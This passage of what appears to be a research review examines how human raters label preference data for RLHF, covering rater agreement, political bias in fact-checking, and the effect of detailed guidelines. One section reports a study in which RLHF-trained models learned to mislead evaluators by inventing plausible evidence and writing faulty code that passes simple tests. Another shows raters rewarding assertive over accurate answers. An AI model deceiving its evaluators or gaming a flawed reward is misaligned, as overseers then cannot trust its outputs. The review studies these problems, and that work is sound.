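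Measured disagreement also depends on the rating scale, particularly whether it allows ties. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares trained raters with members of the public on 209 pairs of answers. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

Agreement also falls when the answers are closer in quality, as it did for the hardest of OpenAI's summary comparisons. The undergraduates' agreement about stories may be so low partly because strong models wrote all the stories. In an earlier study with the same literary criteria but a wider range of quality, the reliability of averaged ratings was 0.60, compared with about 0.27 for the undergraduates. Discussion can raise agreement; according to *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*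 (2023), researchers agreed on about 95% of summary comparisons after talking them over.

Agreement may also depend on raters' expertise. Besides doctoral students, Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other. If a developer sends medical questions to doctors and questions of tone to crowd workers, higher agreement on the medical questions might reflect the doctors' training as much as the type of question.

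Finally, researchers often discard disagreements before they measure agreement. The kappa for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 was 0.47 at first. It rose to 0.71 after Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest of up to five scores. Dropping the most contested answers raised it to 0.79. When Zhang and colleagues restored all the ratings and measured agreement on which answer was better, kappa was 0.39.

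### When disagreement follows an attribute

Low agreement doesn't show that raters' backgrounds or opinions affected their labels. Nakamura and colleagues' three coders had similar training and still agreed no more than chance on emotive rhetoric. To show that an attribute matters, researchers have to find that raters who share it agree more with each other than with raters who don't.

Suppose equal numbers of older and younger raters choose between answers A and B to three prompts.

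| Prompt | Older raters choosing A | Younger raters choosing A | Agreement overall | Within age groups | Between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which soup recipe is better? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Which answer on children's phone use is fairer? | 80% | 20% | 50% | 68% | 32% |
| Which answer on how rotary phones work is accurate? | 100% | 80% | 82% | 84% | 80% |

Raters agree to the same extent overall about soup and children's phone use, but their answers differ by age only on phone use. Changing the age mix of the rater pool would therefore change the most common answer about phone use, but not about soup.

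Prabhakaran and colleagues used the same comparison to test safety labels. If agreement is low both within a group and between that group and everyone else, the task is probably hard for everyone. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) shows why both figures are necessary. When people labelled offensive content, political independents agreed more, both with each other and with everyone else, than members of other groups did. Their judgments were therefore closer to the common view, although their agreement with each other might, on its own, have suggested a distinct point of view.

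Few datasets can be used to compare how labels vary with raters' attributes on opinion items and on factual items. The studies of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 did not test whether disagreements were related to raters' attributes. PRISM records many attributes, and its ranking of models varied by region, but it gave participants no factual standard to apply.

High agreement doesn't rule out an attribute effect either. In the rotary phone example, 90% of raters choose the accurate answer, but every rater who gets it wrong is young. A developer who looked only at overall agreement would see little reason for concern, even though a pool of only young raters would make mistakes twice as often as the mixed pool. The likely cause here is a lack of knowledge, but the figures would be the same if one group rejected the accurate answer because it conflicted with their beliefs.

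## Factual items on which raters' views still matter

Even when a question has a checkable answer, a rater's views can affect the label if the rater does not check the answer or does not accept what they find. A rater may believe a false claim because it suits their politics, or because it sounds right and they have only three minutes to judge it.

### Political claims

In research on crowd fact-checking, people judge claims that professionals have already labelled, so researchers can see where the crowd makes mistakes. *Crowdsourcing truthfulness* (La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2020) found that crowd workers tended to trust content that matched their own beliefs, even when experts had marked it as false. The workers judged statements from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking website, on the site's own scale and on a scale from 0 to 100, according to *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?*, a later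 paper on the same kind of task.

*Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by much of the same team, measured the size of the political differences. About 600 US crowd workers judged 120 statements by US politicians and 60 by Australian ones, balanced across each country's two main parties and across levels of truth. Workers saw each statement, the speaker's name and the year. They had to cite a web page as evidence, using a search engine that hid the professional verdicts. Ten people judged each statement on each of three scales, for 5,400 judgments.

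Workers agreed with each other very little (alpha between 0.07 and 0.13), about as little as the undergraduates who compared stories. But their average ratings clearly separated true statements from false ones once the researchers merged PolitiFact's six levels into two. The low agreement may be partly due to the platform and the task. La Barbera, Maddalena and Soprano later reported significantly higher agreement between workers and experts with a better platform and task design.

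Roitero and colleagues also gave each worker a "discernment" score for how much higher they rated true statements than false ones, relative to other workers. Liberals averaged 0.25 and conservatives −0.21, a gap of 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.88). Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a random liberal would outscore a random conservative about 59% of the time. Workers who opposed a wall on the US border with Mexico outscored those who supported it by 0.55. Party identification made no significant difference, which fits the earlier evidence that opinions on an issue are more informative than broad labels.

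The statements were balanced by party, so if both sides had simply believed their own politicians to the same degree, their average scores would have been the same. The gap could exist because liberals knew more about these claims, checked them more carefully or had more trust in the sources that fact-checkers use, or because PolitiFact's verdicts lean left. The study can't distinguish these explanations, though workers who did better on three short reasoning puzzles also had slightly higher discernment (a correlation of 0.15).

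### What a balanced crowd achieves

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether mixing people from both parties solves the problem. They used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had selected, largely because they were likely to be misleading or were spreading widely. Each of 1,128 US crowd workers read the headlines and opening lines of 20 articles and rated their accuracy on seven related questions. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles.

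Individual workers often misjudged an article, but their average ratings were much more accurate. When workers could see the publisher's name, the average rating of eight workers, balanced by political party, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. For 22 workers, the correlation was 0.66. The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other, so Allen and colleagues conclude that a small, politically balanced crowd can match professionals.

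That comparison favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than the ratings of one. If any two fact-checkers' ratings correlate at 0.62, a fourth fact-checker's ratings should correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. The crowd's correlation was close to 0.72 but below it.

Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even about non-political articles. But a crowd of 26 Democrats was not significantly closer to the fact-checkers than a balanced crowd of the same size, so balancing a large crowd reduced its accuracy only slightly. However, a crowd of Democrats needed only about half as many people as a balanced crowd did to match the level of agreement between fact-checkers.

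Balancing raters politically cancels opposite errors, as with raters L and R, but the average still contains errors that both sides share and part of any error that is more common on one side. Many preference datasets also have too few raters per item to balance. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one, so one person's mistaken belief became the label.

Allen and colleagues also hoped that a balanced crowd would avoid the accusations of liberal bias that fact-checkers face. The evidence is mixed. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (2025), Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but still considered expert panels more legitimate than basic lay panels. They viewed lay panels more favourably when the panels were larger, had better-qualified members or could discuss the case.

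Professional fact-checkers themselves agreed less about political articles (a correlation of 0.56) than about others (0.69), and all three chose the same category for only 49% of articles. Before the main task, the researchers discussed a trial batch with the fact-checkers and found that their disagreements were reasoned rather than careless. A developer who scores raters against one fact-checker's verdicts would therefore count some defensible labels as errors.

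### Confident wording

A rater with no political stake in a claim may still fail to check it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers looked for errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The workers didn't know that the researchers had told the models to write some answers assertively and others cautiously. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

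| Tone of the answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

When the researchers checked the answers themselves, they found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. The crowd marked errors in less than a third as many of the assertive answers. A developer who trusted the crowd would have concluded that the assertive answers were more accurate.

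The researchers' percentages appear to be based on only about 50 to 60 answers for each tone, and the researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The crowd's figures also probably come from a vote among several raters, which would leave out any error that only one person noticed. Even so, the crowd missed so many errors that these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

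Limited effort is a likely cause. Judging by the pay rates, a typical rater spent under three minutes on a pair of answers and had to check both for seven kinds of error. Raters also seem to have relied on their overall impressions. When Hosking and colleagues showed an answer beside the wrong prompt, raters marked it as less factual, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt.

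Overall quality scores were also higher for more assertive answers (a correlation of 0.68), so training on them could make a model sound more certain without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways too.

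### Training a model to convince

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared the same models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

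For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Change in approval of all answers |
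|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

People approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward model, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

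The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented more plausible evidence and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests people wrote.

Lower effort doesn't explain the result. Raters earned more for correct judgments and used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

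Giving the original raters more time might not prevent this. The people whose judgments trained the first reward model for the reading task had no time limit, yet the model trained with it still misled evaluators who had one. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or time, so the study doesn't show how much either would help. They suggest giving raters AI-written critiques or test cases, but note that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

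The percentages in both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since the models they used were far weaker than those of 2026. The labels are weak because raters have limited knowledge, time and effort, and a model that writes better could exploit those limits more easily. The same limits may also give raters' political views more influence, though neither study tested this. A rater who can't check a claim has to judge whether it sounds plausible, which depends partly on what they already believe.

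### Reward models trained on true and false statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that a reward model can lean left even when it is trained only on statements labelled true or false. A developer might train a model this way to avoid raters' opinions altogether.

The researchers used four datasets. FEVER contains claims about people, places and other subjects drawn from Wikipedia, SciQ contains science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit false answers. They created the fourth by having GPT-4 and Gemini write 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods. On each dataset, they trained three sizes of Pythia, a language model that had received no training on human preferences. The resulting 12 reward models learned to score true statements above false ones.

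The researchers then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. One pair matches a left-leaning claim that investing in clean energy will create jobs with a right-leaning claim that subsidies for it distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. In 11 of 12 cases, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap usually grew with model size, which ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

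Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further. The models differed in training data and method too, so size may not be the reason.

The lean varied by topic. The table shows the gap in score between the two sides for each topic, calculated by combining the overall and topic-specific effects from the researchers' regressions. The columns use different scales, so the gaps are comparable only within a column.

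| Topic | Trained on true and false statements | Trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | 0.23 to the left | 0.67 to the left |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.12 to the left | 0.54 to the left |
| Renewable energy | 0.11 to the left | 0.86 to the left |
| Climate change | 0.07 to the left | 1.37 to the left |
| Taxation | 0.03 to the right | 0.13 to the right |
| Death penalty | 0.15 to the right | 0.48 to the left |

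The gaps in the first column are small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.23 gives the left-leaning statement a 56% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 0.07 gives it a 52% chance. But a small lean that persists across thousands of comparisons could still affect training.

### Where the lean could come from

Raters' political views are an obvious possible cause of political bias in the three public models, but a less likely one in the 12 that learned from true and false statements, because nobody compared political answers to produce those labels. People's views could still have influenced the 12 models indirectly, through their choice of which falsehoods to include or through GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from human feedback. Fulay and colleagues did not test either possibility.

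The researchers tested whether political topics in the training data caused the lean. Using a keyword search and then a manual check, they found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. They removed this content before training, but the lean still appeared. Openly political examples are therefore an unlikely cause, but the choice of non-political facts could still matter. For instance, a collection of popular misconceptions might include more errors associated with one political side.

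The researchers also tested for stylistic cues. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a model could learn to penalise the wording instead of the falsehood. They trained a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to that of the Pythia models. That finding rules out only simple cues, and GPT-3.5 may also have written the two sides' test statements in different styles.

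Pythia may have learned during pretraining that certain political positions often appear alongside accurate or scientific writing. Training it to reward true statements could then raise its scores for those positions. Fulay and colleagues suggest that pretraining contributes to the differences between topics, but they did not test this. Larger models show a stronger political lean, which fits this explanation because they can learn more associations, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

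Finally, some positions may have better factual support. A statement that clean energy will create jobs is a prediction that evidence can support or undermine, and a model might correctly score it higher. The study did not separate the factual claims in its test statements from the values. The topic results give this explanation only limited support, because the models trained on true and false statements leaned further left on labour unions than on climate change, where this effect would be an obvious one to expect.

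A left-leaning reward model is not yet proof that left-leaning raters trained it. Researchers could test whether the labels cause the lean by training the same models on the same statements with the true and false labels shuffled. If the lean remained, the labels could not be its cause. If it disappeared, the labels would matter, but researchers would still have to find out whether the models had learned about truth, topic or style.

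### Specifying a factual item

One statement that Roitero and colleagues used was the politician Rick Scott's 2014 claim that "Florida ranks first in the nation for access to free prekindergarten", which PolitiFact rated mostly true. A rater has to make several decisions before answering, even though the claim looks easy to check.

The item should specify a **source**, or at least which kinds of source are acceptable. Two rankings could measure access differently, for example by the share of children enrolled or the number of places available. If raters choose the source themselves, those who distrust a government agency or newspaper may reach a different answer from those who trust it. Asking for a link shows the developer which source a rater used, but not which source should determine the correct answer.

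The item also needs a date. Florida could have ranked first in 2014 and third two years later, so a rater who checks the latest figures would mark a statement that was true in 2014 as false. For a chatbot's answer, the relevant date might be when the user asked the question or when the rater judges the reply.

The **standard of proof** is how much evidence a claim needs and how much error raters may overlook. Without a stated standard, one rater may accept a claim that is roughly right while another rejects it for a missing qualification. Finer scales don't solve this. Average crowd ratings rarely differed significantly between neighbouring levels of PolitiFact's six-level scale, so a yes-or-no question with a stated margin of error may be more reliable.

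Finally, raters need a way to say they cannot tell. Allen and colleagues offered this option in one of their questions. Roitero and colleagues' three-level scale had only "in-between", which could mean that a statement was half true or that the worker wasn't sure. Wen and colleagues let people report 50% confidence, but set the payments on the programming task to discourage it. Without such an option, a rater who runs out of time has to guess, and is likely to rely on the answer's tone or their own politics.

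Recording why a rater chose "cannot tell" also helps. If the evidence is missing, an answer that states the claim as fact may deserve a lower score. If the rater lacked time or expertise, the developer should pass the item to someone else. Paying less for "cannot tell" encourages guessing, but paying the same tempts careless raters to choose it every time, so a developer should include some easy-to-check items to catch them.

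A better version of the Florida item might read: "According to the attached 2014 ranking, did Florida have the highest share of four-year-olds in free prekindergarten? Answer yes, no or cannot tell, and copy the figure you used." Raters' politics should have little effect on the answer. But the question's writer still had to choose the ranking and decide that enrolment was the right measure of access. If either choice is politically contested, the disagreement shifts from the raters' answers to the writer's choices.

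## What detailed guidelines do to human labels

The writer of the Florida item had to choose a ranking and a measure before anyone could check the claim. A developer can similarly settle the contested points of a values question in written guidelines and ask raters to apply them. This can greatly reduce disagreement, but raters still have to decide the cases that the guidelines leave open, and the guidelines can reflect the views of whoever writes them.

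### Encouraging or discouraging subjectivity

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of labelling contested material. In descriptive labelling, developers encourage raters to give their own views, as in a survey, and treat disagreement as information about what people believe. In prescriptive labelling, developers write one view into the guidelines and ask every rater to apply it. Disagreement then means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear.

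Researchers who study what people find hateful need descriptive labels, while a social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better, but they criticise datasets whose creators chose neither, because the labels then record neither a range of views nor one consistent standard. The distinction overlaps with Coyne's roles for raters. Prescriptive guidelines suit raters who extend a developer's judgment, and descriptive questions suit raters who supply evidence about what a community thinks.

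To illustrate the contrast, the researchers randomly assigned 60 UK crowd workers to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group received different instructions.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
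| Detailed guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Full written criteria; disregard your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Bare definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines raised agreement a great deal, but a one-sentence definition did not. Raters given only the definition also disagreed about much the same posts as raters giving a personal opinion, which suggests that they relied on their own views. However, only the group with detailed guidelines was asked to disregard their feelings, so that request may account for some of the difference.

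Raters with guidelines used the rarer of the two labels nearly as often as raters using personal judgment, but they agreed more on which posts should get it. The reported figures imply that this label made up about 17% of all labels in the guidelines group and 20% in the personal-judgment group, so the guidelines did not increase agreement simply by pushing nearly every post into one category.

People wrote all these posts, so the experiment doesn't show that guidelines would work equally well on chatbot answers, which are usually longer and rarely abusive. The posts were also unusually contentious, because Röttger and colleagues chose only those on which three earlier raters had split two to one. Raters without guidelines would probably agree more on ordinary posts, which would leave less for guidelines to improve.

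A kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 people applied the same standard, but it doesn't show that the standard was right. Suppose the guidelines had not counted insults aimed at immigrants as hateful, on the grounds that immigrants are not a protected group. Careful raters would have labelled such posts "not hateful" and agreed with each other, even if most of them thought otherwise. The coders in Kraus and Kroll's story about television violence agreed for the same reason.

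High agreement is also compatible with some differences between groups of raters. If men and women had taken opposite sides on 24 of the 200 posts and agreed completely on the other 176, raw agreement would still have been 93.7%. Röttger and colleagues recruited equal numbers of men and women because they expected the two groups to disagree, but they report no results by gender and recorded no other attributes. They warn that guidelines can discourage subjectivity but not eliminate it, because every set of guidelines has gaps and raters may have biases they are unaware of. As an example, they cite work by Sap and colleagues in which targeted instructions reduced but did not remove racial bias in hate-speech labels. They therefore recommend a varied group of raters even for prescriptive labelling.

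### One rule at a time

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) applied a prescriptive approach to model outputs in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. To train Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered questions with evidence from Google searches, they divided the aims of being helpful, correct and harmless into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". Raters could understand each rule without reading the others.

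Researchers trained Sparrow on labels from two kinds of task. In one, raters saw a single rule, tried to get the model to break it in conversation, and then recorded whether it had. In the other, raters picked the best of several replies, with no rule to apply. The training therefore reflected raters' overall preferences as well as the rules.

Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules were better than a general one. They collected 1,078 conversations, about half from people trying to make the model break a specific rule and half from people trying to make it say anything harmful. Other raters then judged each conversation against every specific harm rule and against a general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". Two raters independently judged each combination of conversation and rule.

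Raters agreed more about whether the model had broken any of the specific rules (alpha of 0.53) than about whether it had broken the general rule (0.37). The 95% confidence intervals, 0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46, don't overlap. But no rater judged more than five rules per conversation, so the combined verdict on the specific rules probably pooled several people's judgments. The researchers also discarded "unsure" ratings. Both choices could have affected the size of the gap.

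An alpha of 0.53 is still far from full agreement, perhaps partly because some of the rules require value judgements. The rule on stereotypes, for example, forbids "harmful generalising statements about groups of people", so raters have to decide what is harmful. The rule against a chatbot claiming to have religious beliefs is easier to apply, because raters can nearly always tell whether it has made such a claim. Splitting a broad question into narrow ones reduces the influence of raters' values only if the narrow questions are easier to settle.

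Specific rules can also miss harms. When people looked for any kind of harm, at least 19 of their conversations contained one that no specific rule covered, mostly misleading or dangerous information. But these people seldom tried to obtain financial advice, although their instructions listed it as an example. A developer who relies on specific rules could therefore also ask raters a general question about harm to catch what the rules leave out, and treat the answers as more dependent on the rater.

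### Whole answers and single sentences

A developer can also divide the answer into parts, instead of dividing the standard. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six doctors to rate 300 answers to 100 questions from real patients. Each question had one answer by a physician, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1. Three doctors rated each answer for correctness, for relevance to the question, and for whether it communicated risks such as a drug's side effects.

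The doctors rated some answers as a whole, on a five-point scale for each quality. For other answers, they saw one highlighted sentence at a time, up to six per answer, and rated it in the context of the full answer. They had a detailed codebook in both cases, so the study compares rating whole answers with rating single sentences and doesn't test the effect of having guidelines.

The researchers reduced the five-point scale to three points before they measured agreement. They also tried turning the sentence ratings into a yes-or-no verdict on each answer, counting an answer as incorrect if any sentence in it was incorrect. The table gives both results.

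| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

Judging one sentence at a time helped when rating correctness but hurt when rating relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a doctor can check a single sentence against medical knowledge, but relevance depends on how the sentences work together. A sentence explaining how the liver processes alcohol may be essential to one answer and irrelevant to another.

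Agreement about risks was low under either method. The doctors had to notice what an answer failed to mention, and each had to decide which risks were important enough to include. Raters face the same difficulty with a political answer that omits one side's best argument. The researchers propose testing risk checklists. A codebook could also help by listing the points an answer must cover, but someone would still have to choose those points.

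The figure of 0.90 for correctness makes the method look somewhat better than it is. It is Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters who guess would choose each category equally often. The doctors rated nearly every sentence correct, so two of them would usually have agreed even without much thought. The usual form of kappa would correct for this.

Whether doctors rated whole answers or individual sentences also changed whose answers they judged more accurate. When they rated whole answers, those by physicians averaged 0.78 out of 1 for correctness, while those by the two models scored above 0.9. When they rated sentences, the physicians' answers scored 0.99. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers favoured the models' longer and more polished replies. The doctors may instead have marked down short answers for omissions, which rating single sentences would not capture.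 In either case, a developer who trained a model on the ratings of whole answers would have rewarded something besides accuracy.

Rating six sentences took nearly twice as long as rating the whole answer (460 seconds against 239), though rating only three sentences gave similar results. The study is small and covers questions about primary care. It supports rating individual sentences for facts and whole answers for anything that depends on context.

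### Raters' politics under different definitions

Neither Glaese et al. nor Bologna et al. tested whether more specific questions reduce the influence of raters' backgrounds or opinions. A direct test would use model outputs and vary who the raters are, whether the item concerns opinion or fact, and how detailed the rubric is. A brief search of papers posted since June 2025 found no such experiment, though a wider search might find one.

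The closest study, *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), had 354 people in the US rate news articles for four kinds of bias: linguistic, gender, political and contextual. For each kind, the researchers wrote definitions of three concepts, each in a short and a long version. Every participant received one definition per kind of bias and used it to rate six articles from 1 to 6.

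Longer definitions made little difference. They raised ratings of linguistic bias by about a quarter of a point and had no clear effect on ratings of the other three kinds. People given the same definition agreed only slightly more when it was a long one (alpha of 0.40 against 0.35). Wessel and colleagues had designed the long versions to explain the same concept more fully, with more examples. Guidelines probably reduce disagreement when they specify how to label borderline cases, which extra explanation doesn't necessarily do. This may explain the apparent conflict with Röttger and colleagues' results.

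Wessel and colleagues also report that political orientation affected ratings by no more than 0.10 points, but there are three reasons to doubt that this shows a definition keeps politics out. First, if the limit applies to each step on their eight-point political scale, as is usual in such models, people at opposite ends could still differ by up to 0.7 points. Second, the articles came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Conservatives may have seen more bias than liberals in the left-leaning articles and less in the right-leaning ones, and the two effects would cancel in the average, as they did for raters L and R. Third, every participant had a definition, so the study can't show how much politics would have affected ratings without one.

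### The same label for different reasons

Raters who agree on a label may not have applied the same guideline, or any guideline. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four people and 200 sentences from news articles. Two people labelled each sentence as subjective or objective in the usual way, with 12 written guidelines to consult. The other two never saw the labels and recorded only which guidelines applied to each sentence. The researchers then converted those choices into labels.

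The pair who chose guidelines agreed moderately on the resulting labels (alpha of 0.46 in the first batch of 100 sentences and 0.58 in the second), but less on the guidelines (0.29 and 0.39). Some gap is expected because several guidelines lead to the same label, but it means that agreement on labels overstates how consistently people apply the guidelines.

The pair who worked in the usual way said they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and came to rely more on their own criteria. They may have memorised the guidelines by then or drifted away from them, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which. Having raters record which guidelines they used would settle this, but it took about 150 minutes per batch instead of 60. A developer could ask for these records on a small sample. With only two people per method, the exact figures are unreliable.

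### When principles conflict or do not apply

Even a rater who applies every principle faithfully may have to choose between them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this room for choice discretion, by analogy with a judge's discretion in applying the law. They measure it by asking which of two answers each principle favours on its own. A principle can favour answer A, favour answer B or favour neither, so every pair falls into one of three categories:

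- **Consensus**: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict**: at least one principle favours A, and at least one favours B.
- **Indifference**: no principle favours either answer.

Under consensus, the principles determine the label and the rater has no discretion. Under conflict, the rater has to decide which principle matters more. Under indifference, the principles give no guidance.

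In one of their examples, from Anthropic's harmlessness data, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. In answer A, the assistant asks whether it would help to know how belief in God can be good for the friend, and in answer B it asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. The researchers compared the answers on 21 principles.

| Principle | Answer it favours |
|---|---|
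| Balance both sides | A |
| Avoid harm | A |
| Be helpful | B |
| Be obedient | B |
| The other 17 | Neither |

This is a conflict, and the human rater chose A. The rater may have valued balance over helpfulness, been religious and disliked the request, or found B too short, but the label is the same in each case. If "be helpful" and "be obedient" had favoured neither answer, the pair would have been a consensus for A, and a rater who chose B would have gone against the principles.

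Buyl and colleagues call the share of consensus pairs on which a rater does this **discretion arbitrariness**. For conflicts, they measure the **supremacy** of one principle over another:

supremacy of c over d = pairs where the rater sides with c / pairs where c and d favour different answers

In the atheism example, the rater's choice counts as a win for "avoid harm" over "be helpful". If those two principles conflict on 50 pairs and the rater sides with "avoid harm" on 35, the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 0.70, and that of "be helpful" over "avoid harm" is 0.30.

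The researchers summarise these contests by giving each principle a **priority** weight, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two weights determines the odds that one principle wins, through the same formula that turns reward scores into preferences. With only these two principles, a supremacy of 0.70 corresponds to a difference of ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. With 21 principles, the researchers fit all the weights together to the observed wins. They compare two raters by their **discretion discrepancy**, which is roughly the share of principle pairs that the raters rank in opposite order.

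### What people and models did with their discretion

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to about 2,400 pairs from Anthropic's data and 16,400 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They used GPT-4o to label which answer each principle favoured. Principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of the pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. The table shows how often raters went against a consensus, and how far models' ranking of the principles differed from people's.

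| Rater | Against consensus, Anthropic | Against consensus, PKU | Discrepancy from people, Anthropic | Discrepancy from people, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Two reward models trained on each dataset | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 53% | 16% |

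In Anthropic's data, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom, as expected in data about harmlessness. No principle took priority in every conflict. The three commercial models, all since superseded, had broadly similar rankings to each other, with support for democracy and respect for human rights near the top.

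The PKU results also show that changing the question changed people's apparent priorities at least as much as replacing the people with a model. Raters judged which answer was more helpful, which was safer, and which was better overall. The ranking of principles implied by their safety judgments differed by 32% from the ranking implied by their overall preferences, while GPT-4o's ranking differed less from that overall ranking.

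The word "arbitrary" is too harsh for the human results. The researchers took their 21 principles from a separate project on public input into chatbot rules, so the raters had not received them as instructions. Anthropic had let its workers use their own intuitions, so a worker could go against a principle without making a mistake. A consensus can also rest on as little as one principle, if that principle favours an answer and the other 20 favour neither.

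Using GPT-4o to apply the principles causes a further problem, which Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. If GPT-4o misapplied a principle, a rater who disagreed with it would look arbitrary, and GPT-4o's own near-perfect score shows mainly that it agreed with itself. The figures therefore measure how well one list of principles, as GPT-4o applies it, accounts for the labels, rather than how often raters misuse their discretion.

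The three categories are still useful for writing a rubric. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles covers more pairs but tends to create more conflicts, while narrowing principles reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs uncovered. A rubric writer can settle conflicts by ranking the principles, for instance by putting safety before helpfulness. The writer would then also have to define how small a risk raters may ignore, since almost any medical or legal answer carries some risk.

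Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that no list of rules can remove this need for judgment. A principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't specify which facts of a case are relevant or how much weight they deserve, and a further rule about relevance would itself need interpreting. The judgment may also be hidden in the instructions, the rules for breaking ties or the method for combining labels. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show how much room for judgment remains, and detailed guidelines left little room for it with the tweets in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

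### Checking features and judging violations

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that asking raters only factual questions and letting a formula produce the verdict gives different results from asking people whether a rule was broken. A rubric's author might use the factual questions to avoid value judgments. If a policy forbids answers that recommend a drug dose, for example, raters could report whether the answer contains a dose, and software could mark the violation.

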